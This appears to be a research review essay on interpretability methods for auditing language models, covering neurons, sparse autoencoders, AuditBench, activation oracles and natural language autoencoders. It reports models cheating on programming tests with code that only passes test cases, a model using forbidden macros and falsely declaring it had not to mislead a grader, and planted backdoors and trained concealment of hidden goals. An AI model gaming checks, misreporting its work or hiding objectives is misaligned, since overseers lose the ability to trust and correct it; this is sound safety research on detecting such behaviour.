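All of these results are best when neurons fire strongly. Neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their strengths or below the 3rd, where the descriptions are also most accurate. This is useful for explaining typical behaviour but less reassuring for someone looking for a hidden trigger. The trigger might be a rare mode like the tornado one, which a description could omit while barely lowering its score.

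Much depends on the texts used in the tests, as testingthewaters (2026) argued a few days later in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. People want to interpret models partly to anticipate their behaviour in new situations, so it matters whether the descriptions still work on unfamiliar inputs. The post suggests trying jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), random gibberish, strange tokens that models handle oddly, system prompts, and puzzles whose rules the model must learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes judging an interpretation by whether it tells people more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt.

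### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron's output vector $w_i$ is the same every time it fires, and it may have a clear meaning even when the neuron's triggers look unrelated. Shone and Dunlap (2026) pursued this idea during a fellowship at Anthropic. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, uses it to answer three common objections to using neurons as units: that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that a concept's representation changes from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons.

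One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It contributes the token "John" both when the model is asked about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's triggers mix computer security with the Bible, but it has one simple effect on the output. An automated description of the neuron, based on when it fires, did not mention "John".

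In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But a neuron could still contribute one concept in one context and a different one in another, so an auditor who read only one of those contexts would miss the other concept.

To test the second objection, Shone and Dunlap moved the outputs of neurons to other layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers, so someone building a list of concepts would not need a separate entry for each concept at every layer.

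The third objection is partly correct. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still follow how the model recalls it. Deleting the fact is harder, since there is no single neuron to remove.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives some reason not to assume that a fixed vector has a fixed meaning. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on which of four strengths it had. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated one. Both results could apply to neurons, since they also vary in strength and the MLP always adds many of their outputs together. However, Hewitt searched for vectors that behave like this, and nobody has shown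 that a model's own neurons commonly do. Still, the experiment shows that a neuron's effect at one strength may be a poor guide to its effect at another, which researchers can check by varying the strength.

### Neurons as safety tools

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for several safety tasks in open-weight models. SAEs, probes and steering vectors all require training, labelled examples or both. Neurons require neither, but using them does require choosing the right ones. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and their apparent outputs, with help from either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search.

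The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, such as probes. Neurons are therefore most attractive when someone needs to detect something new and has no examples yet.

Shone and Dunlap steered a model by adding a neuron's output vector $w_i$ to the residual stream in place of a trained steering vector. In effect, this makes the model behave as though the neuron were firing. It worked about as well as trained methods, which is somewhat surprising because a neuron's direction isn't optimized for steering the way a trained vector is. But the network has so many neurons that one often points in a useful direction.

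Neurons have a further advantage when researchers compare two versions of a model. Finetuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model, changes a neuron's weights but not its place in the network, so neuron 2760 in layer 28 of one version corresponds to the same neuron in the other without any matching. Two SAEs trained separately on the two versions would differ for reasons unrelated to the finetuning, as the experiments with random seeds showed.

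Shone and Dunlap used this correspondence to audit models that researchers had deliberately given hidden flaws. Some had backdoors, behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Others misbehaved widely after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour (emergent misalignment), or had picked up traits from training data that seemed unrelated to those traits (subliminal learning). By comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, Shone and Dunlap could identify neurons behind the trained behaviour, and they built methods that find the behaviour from the weights. The neurons helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also found that finetuning reuses functions the neurons already had from their original training.

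Comparing a model with its original version is promising for finding hidden objectives, a use that has its own benchmark. But an outside auditor often won't have the original, and the comparison would not reveal a flaw that was already present in it.

Their other case study concerned unlearning, training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. They examined published models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Methods whose effects generalised seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor, with a mechanism that detects the topic and suppresses the answer. A test of the model's answers could easily miss this, because a model may answer wrongly whether it suppresses a fact or lacks it.

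These applications do not depend on neurons being canonical. A neuron that steers well is useful even if it has other functions, so pragmatists could adopt all of these methods without accepting anything else in Cammarata's essay. The unlearning result comes closest to requiring canonical neurons, because a developer would want to know that no trace of the facts remains anywhere in the network, but Shone and Dunlap only needed to find that some trace did.

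### Larger models use more neurons

The strongest reply so far concerns sparsity, the finding that only a few neurons matter at a time. Tigges and colleagues had measured it in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured it in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense and six mixtures of experts. The measure was the smallest share of neurons that a model could keep on each token without its loss rising by more than 2.9%, the rise that Tigges and colleagues had reported.

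In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest (roughly 1.33 million against 37,000), so the number needed was still about 20 times higher. The other families followed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

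| Dense family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The falling share would be expected if neurons become more specialised as models grow, which fits Cammarata's account. The rising number matters more to someone trying to read everything that contributes to one token, because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions. The size of that increase may be slightly misleading. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute increase for them, and some of the extra neurons may be needed only to stay within that stricter limit.

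The count also does not contradict Arora and colleagues, because a circuit contains the neurons that matter for one behaviour, whereas inneratom-ai counted those needed to keep a model's predictions nearly intact on text in general. In the post, inneratom-ai credits November 2025 work by the research group Transluce showing that circuits made of neurons can be small and still reflect what the model does.

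inneratom-ai also found that the headline figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends on what one counts. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer, or 7.8%, but left alone a shared expert that processes every token. Including the shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. If all the active neurons competed on equal terms, 12% would be enough. The model is still sparse by any of these measures, though less so than 7.8% suggests.

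In two mixture-of-experts models, the experts' neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. The result may be different there, because the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. They also left Cammarata's 90% estimate for a later study, so their results concern how many neurons a model uses, not how many meanings each one has.

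### How close neurons come to a canonical basis

Neurons satisfy uniqueness more easily than any trained dictionary, because retraining an SAE can change its latents but does not change the network's neurons. Retraining the network does change its neurons. When Bricken and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of their language model, the neurons matched less well than the SAE latents did. This is a problem for someone who hopes to reuse a list of neuron descriptions on the next model, though not for someone auditing a single finished model.

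Agreeing to use neurons as the units also does not guarantee that descriptions of what they do will be reproducible. As Shone and Dunlap note, earlier researchers found that the explanation of a neuron can change with the dataset used to produce it, and the "John" neuron shows that a description based on what triggers a neuron can be far from what the neuron does. Two auditors could therefore look at the same neuron and disagree about whether it is dangerous.

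Neurons fully account for the MLP layers but not for the rest of the model. Their outputs add up exactly to what each MLP writes, so there is no reconstruction error. But language models also have attention layers, which move information between tokens and write to the same residual stream without using neurons. A model might combine two harmless pieces of a prompt through attention, and a list of neurons would show only what the MLPs did before and after.

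The residual stream may need a dictionary of its own. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression through superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, that correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLPs do. Linsefors also notes that VPD, a method from Goodfire for splitting a network's parameters into components, found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. With fewer components than neurons, the network has no need to fit several into one neuron. But the difference in number also suggests that the components VPD finds are not simply the neurons.

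A different problem arises when the network represents a concept with a combination of neurons. The full set of neurons contains all the information about the concept, but no single neuron corresponds to it. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* gives evidence of this by comparing the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which the network's activations vary the most. The neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations, because AlexNet spreads its representations over many of them. Cammarata could fairly reply that AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, and that newer designs made the neurons of image models much easier to interpret. That is plausible for images, but nobody has yet settled how much combinations matter in large language models.

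The case for neurons is weakest on atomicity, the requirement that a canonical unit have no simpler meaningful parts. Tigges and colleagues call neurons atomic units of computation, and in one sense they are, since the network computes each neuron's strength as a single number and passes it on whole. But the Colorado neuron has at least two meaningful parts, and Cammarata estimates that about 7% of poles in Qwen3-32B have two jobs. Even a neuron with one job may be a compound. In Cammarata's image models, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. The base64 latent split in much the same way when Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary. How fine the neurons are depends on the size of the network instead of a researcher's choice of dictionary size, so it is less arbitrary, but this doesn't make the neurons simple.

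Even if all of these problems disappeared and every neuron had one clear meaning, people would still have to work out how the neurons affect one another, and a million neurons form about 500 billion pairs. If neuron $i$ comes before neuron $j$, one might read their direct connection from the weights as the inner product $\langle g_j, w_i\rangle$ of neuron $j$'s gate vector and neuron $i$'s output vector. (The effect through $u_j$ has the same form.) But a layer's neurons usually outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so their vectors cannot all be at right angles, and many pairs will have a sizeable product without reflecting a meaningful connection.

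Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They regard neurons as polysemantic and worked with learned features in a one-layer model, but their argument applies to any readable units that pass information through a narrow channel. Even a perfect set of features would have interference weights. Earlier work at Anthropic found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens because the connected features were never active together.

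An auditor who read every large weight as part of a mechanism would therefore find many circuits that never operate. Ignoring connections that do nothing on ordinary text is also risky. Such a connection may be interference, or it may belong to a mechanism whose trigger has not yet appeared, and describing the two neurons it connects does not show which.

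## Finding a hidden objective

In an alignment audit, investigators look for goals or tendencies that a model does not reveal when asked. They aim to show that a particular objective is present. An SAE latent can suggest an objective to test for, and the model's behaviour can then confirm it. For example, if a latent suggests that a model favours one country's foreign policy, the auditor can ask the same policy questions about several countries and compare the answers. If the answers show the bias, it no longer matters whether the latent was atomic or whether a second SAE training run would have found it.

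Behaviour cannot always show whether a model has a hidden objective. The model may not have acted on it yet, or may act on it only after an unknown trigger. The latent is then a large part of the evidence, so it is reasonable to ask whether it would appear again if training were repeated with a different random seed.

### How much a partial dictionary can catch

Suppose that a dictionary covers 60% of the features relevant to hidden goals, and that one particular goal leaves traces in five such features. If the dictionary captures each trace independently of the others, the chance that it captures at least one is

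$$1-(1-0.6)^5 = 1-0.4^5 \approx 0.99 .$$

The chance that it captures all five is only $0.6^5$, about 8%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a dictionary that is unlikely to be complete could still be very good for finding leads.

The weakest assumption here is that the dictionary catches or misses each trace independently. SAEs tend to miss rare features, so if a goal concerns a rare subject, the dictionary may miss all of its traces for the same reason. Coverage could average 60% but be 90% for common subjects and 30% for rare ones, in which case the chance of catching a rare goal falls to $1-0.7^5$, or 83%. Concealment is a more serious problem, because a model that suppressed everything related to its goal whenever its input looked like an audit would remove all five traces together. In the extreme case where the traces always appear or vanish as a group, the chance of catching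 the goal is 60%, the same as with a single trace.

The auditor also has to recognise that a trace matters, which limits how much better coverage can help. If the auditor recognises only one relevant latent in five, each trace leads to a discovery with probability 0.12, and the chance of at least one discovery is $1-0.88^5$, or 47%.

### AuditBench

To measure how well an auditing method works, researchers need models whose hidden traits they already know, so they usually plant those traits themselves. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered an objective planted in a single model. Human teams are hard to recruit, and they can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it 56 models to investigate.

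All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in certain settings. For example, one version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives nothing but positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

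Each behaviour comes in four versions, because the researchers combined two ways of implanting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. They implanted it either with 3,000 chat transcripts in which an assistant displays the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary chats, or with 40,000 synthetic documents reporting that evaluators had observed it in PRISM-4. Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers collected confessions from a stand-in model and rewrote them to remove the secret. The milder training against confession taught the models to imitate the rewritten answers. The harsher training, which used a method called KTO, also penalised the original confessions.

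The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with the target, used whatever extra tool it had, and submitted ten guesses after writing 25,000 tokens. The researchers repeated the audit 16 times for each model and set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the ten guesses described the behaviour. This scoring is generous, because a real auditor would still need to work out which guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it lets the agent do | Success rate |
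|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering | Compare normal replies with replies steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Petri transcripts | Read conversations in which another agent probed the model | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Choose the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Have the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Have the model continue plain text outside a chat | 58.0% |

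"Scaffolded" means another model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returns all the results. Without scaffolding, the last three techniques scored 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than ordinary chat.

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals, but their advantage came mostly from models trained on documents. On those models, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after the harsher training. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, and the four groups of models are equal in size, so its success rate on models trained on transcripts was only about 31%. A model trained on thousands of reports about PRISM-4 probably writes similar reports when it continues plain text, but a model that acquired its objective in some other way might not.

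Tools that read or alter activations helped most with the easiest group, the models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference with transcript-trained models given the milder training. After the harsher training, agents with these tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than agents without them. SAEs gave little benefit in any of the four groups.

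SAEs clearly helped in one case that the averages obscure. A model in the easiest group expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever someone brought up specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. The latents gave the agent only a topic to investigate, and it worked out the objective from the model's behaviour, which is how a partial dictionary should work. But three other tools did better on the same model, succeeding in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, and two of them used no activations.

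The results also give some reason to doubt that different chances to discover a hidden objective are independent. Transcript-trained models with the harsher training were the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2%. Nine of the twelve added tools lowered the agent's success on these models, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points. One kind of training against confession weakened nearly every method at once, although it did not target most of them, so an auditor who tried all twelve would gain much less than they would from twelve independent chances.

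### From evidence to a correct guess

Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that several tools produced good evidence without making the agent more successful, and called this the tool-to-agent gap. They tested the tools' outputs separately by telling another model the true behaviour and asking whether each output pointed towards it. Recognising that evidence fits a known behaviour is much easier than the agent's task of working out the behaviour from the evidence.

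In two-thirds of the runs where agents could use unscaffolded text completion, they never tried it. Other agents used prefilling, but only to make the model begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway.

Noisy tools also hurt the agents' performance. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and agents spent their time on these false leads. Agents with Petri's transcripts questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them, and many of their questions tested ideas taken from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. In the easiest group, steering reduced success by 11 points and the transcripts reduced it by 5.

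The failure most relevant to the debate about dictionaries involves a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. The SAE had a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was close to the right subject. Agents saw it but asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and did not check for this kind of cheating. A canonical basis might have offered a more specific clue, but it would also have contained a great many other entries, and the agent would still have had to work out what to try next. More capable agents may follow up on such clues better, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards.

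### Models that answer questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. It replaces the work of interpreting latents with a question such as "What is the secret word?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the target model and put placeholder tokens in its prompt. At each placeholder they add an activation $v$ from the target, rescaled to match the oracle's own activation $h$:

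$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

They then finetune the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. These include questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the tokens just before or after the activation. For an 8-billion-parameter model, training takes about ten hours on one advanced AI chip.

The oracles could reveal secrets that appeared nowhere in the prompt. In one test, the target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three tests of secret-keeping, oracles beat all the earlier methods that used activations. On two of the three, they also matched or beat the best black-box method. On AuditBench, they were among the strongest tools that use activations, and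 did better than ordinary chat for 8 of the 14 behaviours.

An oracle can answer correctly without learning anything from an activation beyond the surrounding text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this as text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the text from the activation and then answers as any reader of that text could. Karvonen, Chua and their co-authors had tried to rule this out by finetuning models on biographies of invented people and then giving the models only a name. Oracles for open models answered questions about the person's tastes and origins correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained version. So they do recover some knowledge that isn't in the text, though not much.

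Oracles also answer when they should not. They are not trained to express doubt, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that their stated confidence does not reliably indicate whether they are right. It also cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of an oracle's free-text answers were too generic to check. A question can also suggest an answer, so an auditor who asks whether a model is secretly loyal to someone may get a plausible guess about whom.

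### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed the question. Their natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation without anyone saying what to look for. Its two language models, the verbalizer (AV) that writes the description and the reconstructor (AR) that rebuilds the activation from it, both start as copies of the target. If $h$ is the activation and $z$ the description, a text of a few hundred tokens, training makes the average squared error small:

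$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer generates several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

In early experiments without initial training, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a model might be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They also penalised the verbalizer for straying too far from this starting point. The reconstructions accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the activations after the initial training and 60–80% after reinforcement learning. To check whether the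 verbalizer was using a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

An SAE describes activations with a fixed vocabulary of latents. An NLA describes them in free text, so it can describe something that no latent matches, and sampling it again gives a different text. It has no fixed units, so it makes little sense to ask whether they are unique, complete or atomic. If an NLA can find hidden objectives, then finding them does not require a canonical basis, or a dictionary of any kind.

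Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained any plausible cue for it. The model seemed to persistently treat Russian as the user's real first language. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

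NLA descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested more often than its output showed. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this suspicion in the descriptions for 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model's output never mentioned it, and for 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark. The figure for real conversations was below 1%. The measure rose and fell as expected when researchers steered the model towards or away from such awareness, but it does not indicate how strong the model's suspicion was.

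A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to a hidden objective. The model was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added a line to the program declaring that it had not. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, a motive that appeared nowhere in the model's written output. By November 2026, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) described NLAs as common in audits before release.

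### A benchmark that needs the root cause

The planted model from the 2025 exercise is a harder test, because the auditor has to find one objective behind dozens of odd habits. The model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included documents about an invented academic paper listing 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias is that reward models give recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor succeeds only by discovering that the model is knowingly exploiting documented flaws in reward models, so finding one habit, such as adding chocolate to recipes, is not enough.

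Agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time without access to the model's training data, while agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions of the activations mentioned known reward-model biases. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint presented the biases as a general phenomenon, while those from an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits.

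Even a success rate of 12–15% is useful if checking a lead takes little effort. Ten independent audits at 13% would have a 75% chance of at least one success. The chance would be lower for real audits of the same model, because they miss the same kinds of things.

The NLA might not have gotten the motive from the activations. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the planted model, so it already contained what that model had learned from the documents. Some descriptions even named the invented paper, and that name could have come from the verbalizer's weights. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know which activation caused which action, but less to an auditor, because the knowledge came from the suspect model either way.

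SAEs did not reliably help in this benchmark. They had latents for individual habits, including chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. This failure of completeness may be specific to this SAE. In earlier experiments with the same planted model, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the documents about the invented paper and failed with one whose data did not. AuditBench's SAEs likewise came from a public release for the unmodified Llama model, and the agent saw only their strongest latents, at one layer, on 50 fixed prompts. A better dictionary might help much more, and a complete one would by definition include the missing concept, provided the model represents it as a feature. Neither benchmark can show whether an agent would then pick it out.

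### Descriptions that are useful but false

NLAs invent things. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the output of four publicly released NLAs into separate claims and compared each with the text the target model had read. The text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. Given a sentence about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA gave three different names, all wrong. When the researchers trained their own NLAs, they invented more as their reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of invention in NLAs for Claude, so the increase may depend on the model or on how invention is measured.

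The same descriptions were still informative. Given only a description, another model could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a reason why a false description can be informative. Reconstruction rewards a text for identifying an activation, and a false description can do that, just as "the doctor in the grey coat" can pick out the right guest at a party even if she is not a doctor.

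An auditor can partly work around this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more often right than specific details, and that claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear once. They read descriptions for themes and check those themes by other means. But this advice is based on claims about the text, which anyone can check. Nobody knows whether it holds for claims about a model's motives, which are the ones an auditor cares about. AuditBench also showed that agents who follow false leads stop looking elsewhere.

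Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by rewarding verifiably true ones for a short period at the end of training. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that training an NLA for longer can make it worse for auditing. For example, its descriptions became less useful for guessing when a text's author had lived, even as reconstruction kept improving. The DeepMind team reached a similar conclusion about SAEs after spending a year reducing their reconstruction error. A method without a dictionary can still have a training objective that differs from what auditors need.

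### Planted objectives and natural ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from objectives that researchers planted, and these may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared finetuned models with their originals on the first few tokens of random web pages. The average difference in activations often revealed the subject of the finetuning, even though the pages were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the difference corresponded to words about cooking. An agent with this information was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the effect.

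*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) showed that interpretability tools find a planted quirk far more easily after some training methods than after others. The researchers used seven methods to give small models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method they used. Quirks worked into a model's normal training were often harder to detect than quirks added afterwards, and quirks that one model had learned by imitating another were generally much harder. A tool's benchmark score therefore partly depends on how the benchmark's designers trained their models.

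*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs on unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted in the models. None of the three helped an agent predict which changes to a prompt would alter the behaviour. A planted secret tends to show up as a concept that does not belong in the conversation, such as "moon" in an unrelated chat, so an auditor can look for whatever is out of place. Ordinary parts of the prompt, however, caused the natural behaviours. The paper also re-examined four of the published NLA case studies, including the answers in Russian, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone, so an auditor might have reached the NLA's correct leads without it.

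These behaviours were mostly mistakes and oddities caused by something in the prompt. A concealed goal that persisted across conversations might stand out more, as planted goals do, or less, if the model had acquired it gradually over long and varied training.

One new method that uses neither a dictionary nor activations has had some success with natural behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small random share of the finetuned weights change. Under this restriction, the model learns the behaviour readily only if it already has the tendency. They tested the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. For this behaviour, changing 5% of the weights produced 64% of the effect of changing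 all of them. It produced none of the effect for angry outbursts or for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had never elicited from the model. The auditor does not need to know what triggers the behaviour, but does need to suspect it. Comparing neurons before and after finetuning, as Shone and Dunlap did, does not require a suspected behaviour but does require the original model.

An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. AuditBench's hardest models all had a hidden behaviour, yet averaged across tools, the agent failed to guess it correctly in nearly four out of five runs. AuditBench had also checked that each behaviour appeared when the situation called for it. With an unfamiliar model, nobody knows how many objectives there are, how strongly they show, or whether the available tools all miss the same things, so repeated failures to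 find a hidden objective aren't enough to rule one out.

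## Monitoring a known concept

Unlike an auditor who suspects a hidden objective, someone building a monitor already knows what they are looking for. If the monitor should raise an alarm when a user asks for help with a cyberattack, for example, they can collect examples of such requests and of harmless ones. The case for needing a canonical basis is weak when labelled examples are available, though a monitor that uses a dictionary poorly can still miss requests it should flag.

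### Different dictionaries, the same score

The simplest monitor is a linear probe, which requires no feature dictionary. It takes the inner product of an activation $x$ with a weight vector $w$ and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. Designers usually find $w$ by logistic regression, which adjusts the weights so that labelled examples of the concept score high and other examples score low.

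Suppose the designer applies the same weights to an SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead. The score changes by

$$|\langle w, x\rangle - \langle w, \hat{x}\rangle| = |\langle w, x-\hat{x}\rangle| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert .$$

If $w$ has length 1, every harmful prompt scores at least 3, and every harmless prompt scores at most 1, then a threshold of 2 gives the same answers on the reconstructions as on the original activations, as long as the reconstruction error is shorter than 1. This holds for any dictionary, so two dictionaries with no latents in common would both give the right answers if their errors were that small. Their scores could differ by at most $\lVert w\rVert$ times the sum of the lengths of their errors.

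The bound is loose when the error is unrelated to the concept. In 512 dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular, a random error of length 5 would typically move the score by less than 0.2. But an error of length 2 along $w$ moves it by 2, which is enough to make the monitor miss the lowest-scoring harmful prompts. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well overall and still fail for a particular monitor. The monitor needs only a small error along $w$, which is a much weaker requirement than completeness, and a dictionary can meet it even if it reconstructs activations badly overall.

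The reconstruction is a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions, so (leaving out a constant) the score is too:

$$\langle w, \hat{x}\rangle = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\langle w, d_i\rangle .$$

In the coloured-shapes example, a monitor for blue uses one latent if the dictionary has separate colours and shapes, and the sum of three latents if it has combinations. The monitor raises the same alarms in both cases, so it does not need atomic latents either.

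Monitoring also doesn't need latents that would reappear with a different random seed. Once built, a monitor stays fixed, and its designer can measure how well it works on labelled examples. A latent that passes this test is a good detector even if no other training run would find it. Nelson and colleagues' more reproducible SAEs had no advantage here.

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) studied how GPT-2 Small works out which of two named people receives something. They knew which concepts mattered, so they could build a dictionary from labels. The direction for "the recipient is Mary", for example, was the average activation on prompts where that was true, minus the average over all prompts. They judged SAEs against this dictionary, without asking whether an SAE had found the true features or a different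 representation that was just as useful. Some SAEs trained on the same kind of prompts were about as good as the dictionary for editing the names.

### When a monitor reads a single latent

If a designer has no labelled examples and picks a single latent by its description, a monitor that raises an alarm whenever that latent fires can miss instances of the concept. In the nine-latent dictionary, a monitor for blue that read only the "blue square" latent would miss blue circles and blue triangles. The name makes the gap obvious in this case, but a latent's name often doesn't show what the latent leaves out.

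*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a case of what it calls feature absorption in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S" and fired on most words that do, but not on "short". Another latent, which fired on variants of the word "short", fired instead. It pointed only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main latent, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Removing this latent's contribution made the model much worse at naming the first letter of "short". Removing only the part of the contribution outside the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect.

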